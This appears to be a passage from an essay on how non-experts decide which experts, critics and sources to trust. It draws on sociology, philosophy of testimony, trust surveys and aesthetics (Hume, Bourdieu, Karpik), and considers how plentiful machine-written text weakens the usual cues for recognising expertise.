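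Similarity may even affect which experts people trust. In *The Surprising Truth About Trust in Science*, a feature for the journal Nature, Pearson (2026) describes research by the political scientist James Druckman and colleagues, who found that people from groups sceptical of science placed more trust in scientists who shared their characteristics. Women, for instance, trusted female scientists more than male ones. A novice can recognise a similar background at once but has difficulty recognising competence. Similarity is some evidence that an adviser will care about the same things, but not that the adviser knows the subject.

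### Who counts as an expert?

A patient with a sore back could see a surgeon, a physiotherapist or an osteopath, and each might find a different problem. In *The System of Professions* (1988), the American sociologist Andrew Abbott built a theory on such rivalries. He argued that professions compete for "jurisdiction", the accepted right to diagnose and treat a kind of problem. They compete for it in the workplace, in courts and legislatures, and before the public. Abbott traced how Americans with personal troubles turned first to the clergy, then to neurologists who blamed the nerves, and then to psychiatrists.

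Patients choose whom to trust about their unhappiness after earlier contests between professions have largely settled which ones come to mind, which ones the law permits to practise and which ones an insurer will pay. Abbott also thought that a profession's hold on its work is most secure when getting from diagnosis to treatment takes judgement. If a simple rule is enough, a rival can take over the work by learning the rule, and a manufacturer can do so by building the rule into a product.

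Harry Collins and Robert Evans, sociologists at Cardiff University, treat expertise as a real ability that people can have without winning any such contest. They distinguish contributory expertise, the ability to do a field's work, from interactional expertise, the ability to speak its language without practising. People acquire interactional expertise through long conversation with those who do the work. A good medical journalist or the parent of a child with a rare disease may have it.

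The sociologist Harry Collins acquired interactional expertise, the ability to discuss a field competently without practising it, from physicists who study gravitational waves. In a test that Jim Giles described in Nature in 2006, Collins and a physicist each answered seven questions about the field. Nine researchers in the field compared the answers without knowing who had written which. Seven could not decide which of the two was the physicist, and two picked Collins.

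Interactional experts are useful to outsiders because they can follow a technical argument and may have no stake in it. In *The Crisis of Expertise*, Gil Eyal (2019) writes that Collins and his colleagues hope such people will help the public identify who really knows a subject. Collins and Evans suggest that an outsider without this help can look at credentials, track record, or experience. They favour experience because a farmer without qualifications may have spent thirty years on a problem that a qualified person has never worked on. An outsider can often find out who has done the relevant work without understanding the work itself.

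Language models make this advice harder to follow in one respect. A model can write fluently in a field's language without having done any of its work, and it can do so for someone who has neither practised in the field nor spent years among practitioners. Passing the test that Collins passed would no longer show that the person writing the answers understood them. Outsiders can still use experience as a guide, but only if they can confirm it.

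### Why reliance can increase suspicion

Eyal, of Columbia University, offers the most serious sociological objection to the prediction that people will return to experts. He accepts that societies rely on experts more than ever, but argues that this reliance has made people more suspicious of them. In a review of Eyal's book *The Crisis of Expertise*, al-Gharbi (2020) quotes its central claim, that the "scientization" of politics leads to the politicisation of science and that each process strengthens the other.

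The process begins when governments face problems they cannot handle without specialists, such as nuclear fallout, drug side effects or a fragile banking system. Such problems rarely fit inside one field, so several groups can reasonably claim to be the relevant experts, and they contradict each other in public. When radioactive fallout reached the Cumbrian fells in north-west England, officials sent for nuclear scientists, who did not know how caesium moved through the local soil or how the sheep behaved. The farmers knew how the sheep behaved but did not understand the caesium.

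Regulatory scientists have to reach an answer before the science is ready. Eyal compares research, regulation and policy to a three-lane motorway. Pure research is in the slow lane because scientists can always run another experiment, while law and policy are in the fast lane because somebody has to decide. Regulatory science is in the middle lane, where it turns unfinished findings into safety limits, thresholds and guidelines. A researcher may defend an early mistake by saying that science corrects itself in the long run, but that does little to help a patient whose medicine is doing harm now.

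Experts' results depend partly on judgement, and opponents can expose this. For example, experts estimating how dangerous a chemical is must choose whether to count deaths or years of life lost, and they cannot make that choice on scientific grounds alone. Some people also gain from the result and others lose, which gives them reason to hire their own experts. The public also sees regulators change their minds. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) told Americans for decades that the sweetener cyclamate was safe, then banned it as carcinogenic. In the mid-1980s Americans heard that it might not cause cancer after all, and a year later that it was unsafe in combination with saccharin. Eyal asks whether it is irrational to doubt nutritionists after all this.

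Calling in more experts to settle the matter can make things worse, since they may disagree too, and so can an official campaign of reassurance. In 1998, after the scandal over "mad cow" disease, the biotechnology company Monsanto found that British consumers made fairly reasonable estimates of the safety of a genetically modified food, but that their confidence fell sharply when they heard that the government was satisfied with it. Health visitors, the British nurses who visit families with young children, reported that the government's information campaign about the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine made their work harder, because parents felt that officials were steering them. Eyal thinks that trust grows more easily at a routine appointment with a familiar doctor who is willing to answer questions, which is close to Giddens's view.

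Eyal thinks people mainly distrust the research that governments use to make decisions, rather than science in general. There is no public campaign against quantum mechanics, for example. Research used in government decisions is also where a novice most needs someone to believe. If he is right, a growing need for human experts could lead more people to consult them without making anyone more willing to believe them.

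### What surveys show about trust in scientists

The usual reply is that scientists are still trusted more than almost anyone else. The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,111 US adults in October 2025 for *Do Americans Think the Country Is Losing or Gaining Ground in Science?* (Kennedy and Kikuchi, 2026), and 77 per cent were at least fairly confident that scientists act for the public good. The figure was 75 per cent for the military, 57 for religious leaders, 47 for journalists, 37 for business leaders and 27 for elected officials.

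Results elsewhere are similar. Pearson reports that nearly 72,000 people in 68 countries, surveyed in 2022 and 2023, gave scientists an average score of 3.6 out of 5 for trustworthiness. In a 2025 survey of 28 countries by the Edelman Trust Institute, a think tank, 76 per cent of people trusted scientists and 49 per cent trusted government leaders. In an Ipsos poll of more than 23,000 people in 32 countries, scientists ranked among the most trusted professions, below doctors.

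American confidence in scientists fell during the pandemic, from 87 per cent in April 2020 to 73 per cent in 2023, before recovering slightly. Confidence in all eight groups that Pew asked about fell over that period, which suggests that much of the decline was not specific to science. The decline was also concentrated among Republicans, whose confidence fell from 85 per cent in 2020 to 65 per cent in 2025, while confidence among Democrats hardly changed.

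According to Pew Research Center (2026), 80 per cent of Americans had at least a fair amount of confidence in medical scientists in September 2022, two months before the release of ChatGPT, and 79 per cent did in October 2025. Confidence therefore barely changed over three years in which machine output grew rapidly. This is weak evidence about the prediction, because people could consult doctors more often without changing their opinion of them.

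British results look more worrying, partly because of how the pollsters collected them. Herrick and colleagues surveyed more than 4,000 people, according to Times Higher Education's *Science too driven by political causes* (2026). They found that 84 per cent of Britons trust science at least to some extent, and that 34 per cent trust it "a lot", compared with 63 per cent in 2020. The 2020 figure came from landline calls to 1,000 people in the middle of the pandemic. People often give more positive answers to an interviewer, and they were then depending on scientists for a vaccine, so the true fall may be much smaller.

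Eyal warned against taking reassuring surveys at face value, and some of his criticisms apply to the new surveys. Results depend on the answer options people are given. In 2017, 76 per cent of Americans told Pew they had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists, while only 50 per cent of Germans said in another survey that they trusted science. But the German survey had an "undecided" option, which 37 per cent chose. Pew's question also concerns motives, and a person may think scientists mean well and still doubt their advice about diet.

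People also do not always act on the doubts they express. Eyal notes that most people who rate the FDA poorly still take the medicines it approves. Trust and doubt can coexist in the same person, as Giddens also argued. In the British survey, 36 per cent thought that funders' interests ultimately shape scientists' research agendas and conclusions, yet 69 per cent of this group trusted scientists to provide accurate information.

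Recent American data fit Eyal's more specific claim about science that governments use. SSRS's *Americans More Confident in Career Scientists at U.S. Health Agencies Than Leaders* describes a February 2026 survey of 1,650 adults for the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania. People had more confidence in the agencies' career scientists than in their leaders, and more in professional associations than in the agencies. Trust in the three main health agencies had fallen from about 75 per cent in 2024 to just over 60 per cent. But the agencies had come under new and controversial leadership since 2024, so people may have been reacting to particular politicians rather than to regulatory science itself.

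The British evidence suggests that contact with government does not always reduce trust in scientists. On average, Britons rated the scientists who worked on the pandemic as less competent and less open than other scientists. But one group, whom Herrick and colleagues call Rooted Patriots, thought better of them than of scientists in general. These people feel overlooked by political elites and worry more than most about threats, and they seem to have found the scientists reassuring. Another group, who value personal freedom highly and deeply distrust the government, thought worse of them.

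The surveys show that trust in science has not collapsed, but Eyal never claimed it had. They are much weaker evidence against his argument that experts lose trust when their advice becomes part of a political fight. They also point to information overload as a separate problem from distrust. In Britain, 38 per cent of people said there is now too much information to know what is true about science, whereas only 12 per cent said they trust science not much or not at all.

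### What happens when machines add more?

More machine-made information could send some confused people to experts, but the theories differ on how many. Luhmann's theory implies that people will accept some sources, dismiss the rest and rely more on those they keep, rather than sort through all the information. Giddens's account favours sources whom people can meet, such as a GP. It also implies that each meeting carries more risk, since a doctor who repeats a chatbot's mistake could damage a patient's trust in medicine as well as in that doctor. But if trust depends largely on an expert's manner, a chatbot that is patient and courteous at any hour might become an access point itself.

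Katz and Lazarsfeld give more reason to expect people to ask a well-informed friend. The friend may have got the answer from a chatbot, in which case people would be trusting a human for a machine's interpretation. Relying on friends does not fit well with Mukunda's forecast that trust will "recentralize". Each person might rely on fewer sources, as Luhmann's theory suggests, but if everyone relies on different friends, newspapers and laboratories would not necessarily gain authority.

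In Abbott's theory, the outcome depends less on what readers want than on who wins the right to handle each kind of problem. Doctors might use licensing to keep control of diagnosis even if software does it well, or they might lose the routine cases and keep the difficult ones. Eyal gives another reason people might keep a human in charge. He imagines an AI lie detector replacing the jury. It might be right more often, but each of its verdicts would be much harder to defend than the unanimous decision of twelve citizens who had heard both sides.

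Eyal's theory is the least encouraging for experts, because it implies that people would believe them less even while depending on them more. If machines produce more findings and more risks to assess, governments will need more specialists to assess them, which will lead to more public disagreements. Language models also make it easy for every side in a dispute to produce a technical-sounding rebuttal.

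Theorists also disagree about whether experts should show their work. Mukunda expects visible editing to win readers back, and Collins and Evans want outsiders to ask what an expert has actually done. Britons told Herrick and colleagues that openness and accessible findings would do most to strengthen their trust. Yet Giddens thought that professionals keep trust partly by hiding their mistakes, and the vaccine campaign suggests that volunteering too much reassurance can backfire. Eyal suggests answering readily when people ask, which is easier for a family doctor than for a national agency addressing millions.

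All of these theories are consistent with people using experts more, so rising subscriptions to expert newsletters or longer queues at the doctor's surgery would not show which theory is right. It would be more revealing to see what people do when an expert tells them something they do not want to hear and a chatbot or a friend gives them an answer they like better.

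## How can a non-expert tell which expert to believe?

A patient who dislikes a doctor's advice can spend the evening reading about the condition and decide that the doctor is wrong. The philosopher John Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that the patient would usually be more rational to defer. But deferring is wise only if the doctor is competent. Step 5 of the argument, that people choose humans who deserve their trust, therefore also depends on whether novices can tell good experts from bad ones.

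Hardwig held beliefs for which he did not have the evidence himself, such as that smoking causes lung cancer. He could imagine gathering the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them, and some of it would have been too difficult for him, since he had struggled with first-year calculus. He concluded that a novice has good reason to believe a claim if the novice has good reason to think that an expert has good reason to believe it. If such beliefs were irrational, people would become less rational as their society's knowledge grew, because each person could check a smaller share of it.

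Experts depend on other experts, just as non-experts do. Hardwig's example is a physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 working years collecting the data, and five groups then sifted 300,000 events to find 47 of the kind they wanted. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues had reached a particular number in the paper.

Hardwig accepted that novices can spot only the more obvious quacks. They can ask one doctor about another, but then they are relying on another expert. He thought they would still do better by deferring than by judging for themselves, because even a second-rate expert knows more than they do. That is true of a second-rate cardiologist but not of someone selling a fake cure, so his argument assumes that the novice has already avoided the frauds.

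### Should an expert's word replace one's own reasons?

In her 2012 book *Epistemic Authority*, the philosopher Linda Zagzebski argued that learning what an epistemic authority believes gives people a reason that replaces their other reasons rather than adding to them. She adapted this idea, called preemption, from Joseph Raz's theory of political authority. A driver who accepts the authority of the law stops at a red light without weighing the law against being late. Similarly, a patient who accepts a doctor's authority still remembers the article they read last night but no longer uses it to decide what to believe.

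Zagzebski's *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (2014) argues that this kind of deference is justified when novices judge, as conscientiously as they can, that they are more likely to reach the truth by believing the authority than by working out the answer themselves. Her main argument, which also comes from Raz, is that anyone who defers only some of the time will make more mistakes.

Suppose a doctor and a patient each answer 100 yes-or-no questions about the patient's health. The doctor gets 90 right and the patient 60, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on about 42 questions, and the doctor will be right on 36 of those. A patient who always adopts the doctor's answer gets 90 right, while one who keeps their own answer in a random half of the disagreements gets 75.

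Jennifer Lackey, in *Experts and Peer Disagreement* (2018), replies that this argument does not require anyone to replace their reasons. The patient would still get 90 right by keeping their own reasons and letting the doctor's word outweigh them every time. Lackey also thinks people can do better than always deferring, for instance by following an authority except when they know the authority is wrong. In the example, the patient is right in six of the disagreements. If they recognised three of those six and deferred otherwise, they would get 93 right.

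But the patient loses a point each time they wrongly overrule the doctor, so overruling raises their score only if they are right more than half the times they do it. Lackey's policy of making an exception for knowledge can't fail in this way, because nobody can know something false. People can easily be certain of something false, however, and a patient can't always tell whether they know something or are merely certain of it. The success of Lackey's policy of making an exception for certainty therefore depends on how often the patient is right when certain.

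The patient could also suspend judgement whenever they and the doctor disagree. In *Expert-Oriented Abilities vs. Novice-Oriented Abilities*, Michel Croce discusses Arnon Keren's objection that this can reduce errors. In the example, it leaves the patient with 54 true beliefs and 4 false ones, compared with the doctor's 90 and 10. Croce thinks fewer errors don't justify losing so many true beliefs. Zagzebski replies that a good authority will say when the evidence is inconclusive, and the novice can then suspend judgement on the authority's advice. Even so, a patient who suspends judgement about an operation still has to choose whether to have it.

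Zagzebski and Lackey also disagree about what to do when an authority says something outrageous. Zagzebski imagines a doctor who prescribes 4,000 pills an hour for life. She says patients would trust their belief that this dose is too high more than their belief that the doctor is a good guide, and so would stop treating the doctor as an authority. Lackey answers that these patients are weighing the doctor's word against other evidence, which preemption was supposed to rule out. She is also concerned about people who would not notice anything wrong. Someone raised in a white supremacist group may conscientiously judge its leaders to be reliable, because the group supplied the beliefs that person judges by.

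Christoph Jäger, in *Epistemic Authority* (2022), replies that such leaders are not authorities if an authority must know more than their followers. He admits that this does not help followers who have picked the wrong person. According to Jäger, Thomas Grundmann has suggested that novices can still check whether other authorities disagree, whether the claim is logically consistent and whether it conflicts with findings in other fields. These checks are useful, but an isolated group may never hear from the other authorities.

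The best defence of preemption applies only when the expert has already evaluated the novice's evidence. Constantin and Grundmann, in *Epistemic Authority*, argue that experts typically have, and have done it better than the novice. If a doctor has read the article that worried a patient and explains that it concerns a different drug, the patient should stop relying on it. But experts do not always have the novice's evidence. Croce imagines someone who has lost their glasses and thinks they can hear a red cardinal singing. Their sister, who doesn't know the song, looks at the bird and says it is a red cardinal. Her word is better evidence than the song, but the song still adds some support because she did not use it.

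A patient may know something the doctor does not, such as that a drug made them dizzy last year. It is sensible to tell the doctor, which fits Hardwig's view that novices may raise objections but should let experts judge them. This works only if the expert listens. Jäger retells a story from the philosopher Józef Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot carefully calculated that he should cross a certain point at 9,500 feet. His instructor, who knew the route by heart, called this nonsense, told him to fly a different way at 5,500 feet, and took off without explaining. Bocheński followed, and he may well have been right to, but he had no way of knowing whether the instructor had considered his reasons.

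### Advice and understanding

Lackey concludes that people should treat experts as advisers, whose word is evidence to weigh with the other evidence they have. Jurors do this when they hear from experts on both sides of a trial. An adviser must be able to answer questions. Lackey describes an oncologist who hasn't seen a patient's test results and relies solely on a competent colleague's word when she tells him he has pancreatic cancer. The oncologist may know the diagnosis is correct, but she can't explain it or respond if the patient challenges it.

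Lackey thinks that advisers are also easier to identify, because novices who cannot tell which of two experts is more reliable can still tell which one explains the issues more clearly and listens more carefully. That is true, but it does not solve Hardwig's problem. A clear and patient explanation can be wrong, and anyone who wants to look like an expert can now get one from a language model. Lackey also requires advisers to be reasonably reliable, which is the quality novices have most trouble judging, so her account is more useful for using experts than for finding them.

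Jäger objects to preemption mainly because people often want to understand a subject, not only hold true beliefs about it. In *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015), he calls Zagzebski's approach "Hobbesian" and proposes instead a "Socratic" authority, who helps people see how the reasons for and against a claim fit together. Croce gives the example of a cook who thinks tuna tartare needs half an hour in the oven. If a chef just says it doesn't, the cook has one more true belief but still cannot make the dish. A good teacher would explain that the recipe uses raw tuna and want to find out where the cook went wrong.

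Croce replies that the two kinds of authority can coexist. A patient who blames a cough on a cold should simply accept the doctor's view that the cause is acid reflux, but a philosophy student who only memorised the teacher's conclusions would have missed the point. This seems right, and it matters for interpretive authority because people who want a doctor to help them live with a diagnosis need more than to be told what it is.

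### When does a second opinion add anything?

Hardwig thought that when equally good experts disagree, a novice must either suspend belief or choose on a non-rational basis. Alvin Goldman was more hopeful in *Experts* (2001). A patient whose two surgeons disagree may be unable to judge their reasons but still have evidence about which surgeon is more likely to be right. Goldman listed five kinds of evidence: the arguments each expert gives, whether other experts agree, appraisals of the experts (including their credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

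The most natural thing to do is count how many experts are on each side. Goldman showed that this can mislead. If a guru's followers believe whatever the guru believes, asking a hundred of them is no more informative than asking the guru. Once the first source has made a claim, a second source's agreement adds weight only if:

P(second source agrees | first source makes the claim, and it is true) > P(second source agrees | first source makes the claim, and it is false)

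Given what the first source said, the second source must be more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false.

Suppose a novice thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, and a source that is right 80 per cent of the time asserts it. The source is four times as likely to assert the claim if it is true (80 per cent) as if it is false (20 per cent), so the odds that it is true rise from 1:1 to 4:1, a probability of 80 per cent. If two more equally reliable sources independently reach the same conclusion, each multiplies the odds by four again. This raises the odds to 64:1, a probability of about 98.5 per cent.

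But if the second and third sources copied the first, they would have repeated the claim whether it was true or false. Each multiplies the odds by one, so the probability stays at 80 per cent. Goldman notes that a source who repeats only 40 per cent of what another says also adds nothing, if they are no more likely to repeat the true claims than the false ones.

Many real sources are between these extremes. Suppose a science journalist reads the first source and makes some checks. The journalist would repeat the claim 90 per cent of the time if it were true and 60 per cent of the time if it were false. The journalist's agreement then multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 1.5, to 6 to 1, which is a probability of about 86 per cent. So a reader's agreement can count as evidence if the reader might have caught a mistake.

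Suppose that a thousand machine-written pages all draw on one report, which is right 80 per cent of the time, and that each page has a 10 per cent chance of reversing the report's conclusion. A novice who reads one page should give its claim a 74 per cent probability of being true. Reading the other 999 would make the novice almost certain of what the report concluded, but only 80 per cent confident that the conclusion is true, and more pages would not raise that figure. If two independent sources, each also right 80 per cent of the time, supported a claim that all thousand pages contradicted, the odds would still be 4 to 1 in the claim's favour.

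People copied each other long before language models existed, and Goldman also uses rumours as an example. Language models make copies easier to produce and harder to recognise, since they can reword the same report in a thousand styles. Systems from different companies may also repeat the same error if they learned from much of the same text. But a machine-written page can still be useful evidence. A machine that analysed new measurements could add as much evidence as a person who did so, while a hundred people summarising one press release would add very little.

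### Which kinds of evidence survive?

Of the evidence a novice can use to choose between experts, the experts' arguments lose the most value when machines can easily produce text. Goldman distinguished esoteric statements, which a novice cannot check, from exoteric ones, which a novice can. Because much of an expert's argument is esoteric, he suggested that novices watch how the debate goes. If one expert answers every objection while the other never does, the first probably knows more. Goldman warned that skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can look better informed than they are. Now anyone in a written dispute can use a language model to produce a plausible answer to every objection, so having the answers is much weaker evidence of knowledge. It is still some evidence when experts have to answer questions in person and without help.

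Agreement among experts is still useful evidence if the novice can find out how each of them reached their view. Two laboratories that ran separate experiments still count as two sources. Goldman thought that scientists are likely to be at least partly independent of one another because they criticise each other's work. But the number of pages or posts that support a claim was never good evidence for it, and it is worse evidence now that one person can publish thousands.

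Credentials are harder to fake than text if the novice checks them with whoever issued them. A website can call anyone a surgeon, but it can't add them to the official medical register. New qualifications may be less informative than old ones if students earned them through written work that a chatbot could have produced. Goldman pointed out an older weakness, which is that a credential shows that established members of a field approved of someone, so it is only as trustworthy as the field. He cited the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that much of the expertise in the mental health profession was doubtful despite its members' many credentials.

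Interests and biases are often the easiest thing for a novice to discover. Goldman described a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of the reports funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those funded by drug companies. Companies may have chosen to fund the more promising work, so the difference does not prove that money changed anyone's findings, but it is a good reason to ask who paid. Even when machines produce most text, a novice can still investigate the interests of a known author with a known employer, but not those of an author who is anonymous or invented. A bias that affects a whole field is also hard to see from outside, because the other experts a novice might consult will share it.

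Goldman thought that track records might be the best evidence of all. Novices can use them even if they could not judge an expert's answers at the time, because a statement that only experts can judge (esoteric) may later become one that anyone can check (exoteric). In 2001 only an expert could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. Similarly, a driver who could not have diagnosed a fault can see that the car starts after the repair.

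Novices can also use the track records they have checked to judge other experts. If an expert has proved reliable, the people that expert trained or recommended probably know something too, so a few good track records can support trust in a much larger group.

Text that is easy to produce makes track records less reliable only if someone can hide the failures. Suppose a fraudster opens 1,024 accounts and has each answer ten yes-or-no questions about the future at random. On average, one account will get all ten right. The fraudster can delete the others and sell that account's advice. A complete, dated record belonging to one identifiable person protects against this. So do questions with so many possible answers that luck is an unlikely explanation, as in Goldman's example of a doctor who finds the right medicine among tens of thousands. But many novices never see a record. A juror, for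 example, cannot leave the courtroom to find out how often each expert witness has been right.

### Researching the expert or researching the question?

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson thought that most people could gather enough of this evidence with ordinary web searches. In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011), she proposed that they check whether a person has the right training and a research record in the field, whether the person has been dishonest or has a conflict of interest, and whether the person answers criticism or keeps repeating refuted claims. They should then check whether the people who pass these tests agree. Using climate change as her example, Anderson argued that someone with an ordinary education could reach the right answer without assessing any climate science. In her view, most people who rejected the scientific consensus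 were able to find it, but misleading news coverage and like-minded social groups got in the way.

Her method still works for climate change, where the main scientific bodies have published their conclusions and the prominent dissenters are real people with long public histories. It works less well when a novice searches online for an unfamiliar name. In an afternoon, one person can now give an invented nutritionist a biography, a long list of articles and admiring profiles on several websites. Even searches about ordinary tasks often return machine-written sites, as He and Govindan found.

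A novice can avoid much of this by checking a professional register, a university's staff list or a journal's retraction notices instead of trusting general search results. But this method is narrower than Anderson's, and it only helps people who already know which institutions are genuine and are willing to believe them. It is also slow, so someone might reasonably spend an hour checking a surgeon but not the author of every article about vitamins.

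Searching for the answer itself is riskier. *Online Searches to Evaluate Misinformation Can Increase Its Perceived Veracity* (Aslett et al., 2024) found across five experiments that people who searched online to evaluate false news articles became more likely to believe them. The effect was concentrated among people whose searches returned low-quality sites. Anderson's method might have protected them, because it directs attention to who is making the claim.

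In *Do Your Own Research!* (2022), the philosopher Neil Levy argues against this kind of research more generally, saying that novices who investigate an expert topic to find out the truth are likely to end up with less knowledge than if they had accepted expert testimony. One reason is that a bad argument can look good to someone without the training to see its flaws. A person reading about vaccines, for example, may find an alarming number of reported deaths and not know how many deaths doctors would expect in a group of that size anyway. Hardwig similarly wrote that patients should not read up on their problem and then diagnose themselves.

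Levy agrees that research can improve people's understanding even when it does not give them knowledge, so he does not want them to stop reading. He recommends that they explore a subject without expecting to settle it, and keep believing the experts if they find an objection they cannot answer. This preserves much of what Jäger values about understanding. The advice will seem dogmatic to many people, and it would be bad for someone whose experts are frauds. That person needs to investigate the experts, which Levy's argument against researching the question does not rule out.

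Chatbots make the mistake Levy describes more tempting. A patient can now get a fluent explanation of a drug trial in seconds and ask as many questions as they like. This may help them understand what the doctor said, but it may also make them overestimate their ability to judge whether the doctor was right. Whether they could rationally defer to the chatbot instead is a separate question.

### Fields without an outside test

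All these methods are weakest where novices can never see whether the expert was right. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls such fields "cognitive islands" in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers* (2018). A person needs expertise to recognise expertise in these fields, because they have no test that an outsider could use and no connection to another field that has one. Almost nobody can follow theoretical physics, but it is not an island because engineers use it to build things that visibly work. Ethics may well be one. Lackey quotes the philosopher Sarah McGrath, who points out that people have no uncontroversial way to check which moral experts are right.

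Someone on a cognitive island has to choose advisers using the same judgement they want those advisers to improve. A man who wants to become wiser about how to treat other people, but mistakes harshness for honesty, is likely to choose a harsh teacher. The teacher's lessons then make harshness seem even more admirable, so he chooses a worse teacher next time. Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber. Even if the man is sincere and hard-working, those qualities will not save him, because he is using them to follow bad advice more faithfully.

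Nguyen argues that people in this position still have some ways of finding experts. Goldman's condition suggests one precaution, consulting advisers who did not learn from each other. If they disagree, the novice at least discovers that there is something to think about. This is harder when text is now so easy to produce, since the man could find any number of articles praising harshness and mistake them for separate opinions. He would do better to look for a few people whose teachers and influences he can trace, including some he does not immediately like.

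## What makes a critic's or curator's taste worth following?

No later event will settle whether a critic was right to call an album the best of the year, whereas a patient can eventually find out whether a tablet lowered their blood pressure. Questions of taste therefore resemble cognitive islands, subjects where people need good judgement themselves to recognise it in others.

A critic's followers can test a recommendation by playing the album, an advantage that a doctor's patients lack. Someone who tries five of a critic's recommendations and enjoys four has a small track record, but it only shows that the critic is good at guessing what this listener already likes. Many people also hope that a critic will teach them to enjoy something new. Their enjoyment is a weaker test of that, because it may come from admiration for the critic.

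### Hume's five marks of a good judge

The Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), started from two common beliefs that contradict each other. One is that the pleasure somebody takes in a poem can't be wrong, so nobody's taste is better than anyone else's. The other is that some judgements of taste are ridiculous. Hume thought that ranking the minor poet John Ogilby equal to Milton was like calling a molehill as high as Tenerife.

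Hume argued that certain qualities in a work are naturally suited to please people, but that most people are badly placed to notice them. He retold a story from *Don Quixote* in which two men taste a barrel of wine. One likes it except for a slight taste of leather, the other except for a slight taste of iron, and everybody laughs at them. When somebody empties the barrel, they find an old key at the bottom with a leather thong tied to it. Hume added that the men would have had the finer palates even if nobody had found the key, but would have struggled to convince anyone.

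Hume names five marks of a good judge of art. One is delicacy, the ability to pick out small qualities in a mixture. Another is practice in a particular art, which sharpens delicacy, and a third is comparison with better works, which stops a critic from overrating a merely competent one. A good judge also sets aside prejudice, including friendship or rivalry with the author, and has the good sense to see what a work is for and how its parts fit together. Hume's standard of taste is the joint verdict of people who have all five marks, and he thought such people were rare.

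Hume also asked how anyone could tell good critics from pretenders. He answered that whether a person has the five marks of a good critic is a question of fact, which people can argue about with evidence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics*, earlier commentators accused him of circular reasoning, because the best works are those that good critics endorse, and good critics are those who endorse the best works. The five marks avoid this circle, since they describe critics without mentioning their verdicts. Later commentators think the marks lead to a regress instead, because whoever decides whether a critic's responses are delicate enough needs good taste too.

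The regress is a smaller problem for some of the marks than for others. A reader with no ear for opera can still find out how many productions a critic has seen and whether the critic is married to one of the singers. Delicacy is harder to check, unless someone can arrange a test like the key in the barrel.

Hume trusted time to correct most mistakes of taste. Bad writers may be fashionable for a while, but Homer still pleased readers in Paris and London two thousand years after he had pleased Athens. Hume himself thought it as absurd to rank John Bunyan with the essayist Joseph Addison as to rank Ogilby with Milton, yet *The Pilgrim's Progress* has lasted much better than Addison's essays. The test of time also can't help a reader choose between two novels that came out last week.

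Hume also accepted that two good judges will sometimes disagree without either being at fault. A reader's favourite may be Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty. "We choose our favourite author as we do our friend", he wrote, meaning that people look for a temperament like their own. The same seems true of choosing a critic, so two readers can sensibly follow critics who contradict each other, whereas two patients with the same illness would have reason to worry if their doctors did.

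### Whose taste counts as good?

Practice and comparison take time and money, and some children grow up in houses full of books. In *Distinction*, the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu (1984) used surveys from 1960s France to argue that taste comes from upbringing and education rather than nature. Museum visits, concert-going and preferences in painting or music were closely linked to people's level of education, and less closely to their social origin. Origin mattered most for avant-garde art and other things schools did not teach.

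Bourdieu compared looking at a painting to deciphering a code. Someone who has learned the history of painting sees how one style departs from another, while someone who hasn't sees soft skin or cheerful colours. People who learned the code at home as children forget that they ever learned it, so their taste seems natural to them and to others. They can then treat people without that taste as coarse. In Bourdieu's view, this is how art helps make social differences seem deserved, whether or not anyone intends it.

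This is a serious problem for Hume's joint verdict. If the recognised judges all come from similar families and schools, their agreement may reflect a shared upbringing, much as a guru's followers agree because they listen to the same guru. Bourdieu described working-class audiences who wanted a photograph or a play to serve a purpose and judged it partly on moral grounds. Critics trained to admire form would consider these audiences' taste worse, although it is hard to say what mistake the audiences have made.

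But a skill can be real and also unfairly distributed. Children from richer homes are more likely to learn the violin, and those who learn it play better than people who never had lessons. Bourdieu himself held that a person who hasn't learned the artistic code misses much of what is in a painting. His evidence is compatible with critics perceiving things that others miss, but it gives readers a reason to ask whether a critic dislikes a book because it is bad or because of the kind of people who read it.

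It also suggests why some people follow tastemakers. If someone wants to be seen at the right restaurant, a critic whom the right people read is useful even if the food is ordinary. A crowd rating wouldn't serve the same purpose, because going to a restaurant that everybody recommends doesn't set anyone apart.

### Why buyers need somebody's judgement

Wine, novels, films, lawyers and doctors have many qualities that buyers can't put on a single scale, and buyers don't know how good their choice is until they have paid. In *Valuing the Unique*, the French sociologist Lucien Karpik (2010) calls such goods and services singularities. He argues that their sellers compete on quality more than on price, and that buyers depend on "judgment devices", which include critics, guidebooks, labels, brands and rankings.

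In *The Economics of Singular Goods*, a review of the French edition of Karpik's book, Zalio (2008) notes that Karpik reverses the usual problem in economics. Economists mostly study scarcity, but someone looking for a recording of Beethoven's Seventh has too many to choose from, and a guide helps by narrowing the choice. Karpik thus described the first step of the argument about AI, at least for culture, about fifteen years before ChatGPT.

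Some devices describe each product, as a wine guide does, while prizes and music charts only rank products. Some are impersonal, and others depend on knowing people, as when a musician chooses a violin by talking to a maker who shares the same passions. Buyers of great Burgundy tend to know what they like and use a guide to find it, whereas much of the pop audience follows the charts.

Choosing a guide also means choosing what counts as quality. In Karpik's example, the magazine Diapason judged hi-fi equipment by how musical it sounded, while the French retailer Fnac published technical measurements, so buyers who chose between these guides had already partly decided what made a hi-fi good. This influence is close to interpretive authority. A critic who persuades readers that a novel's sentences matter more than its plot changes their future choices, even if they ignore every individual review.

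Karpik's theory strongly supports the idea that people judge sources when they cannot judge products, but it offers much less support for the idea that those sources will be human experts. A sales chart is as much a judgement device as a critic is, and a chatbot's list of ten good restaurants would be one too.

### How consistent are trained judges?

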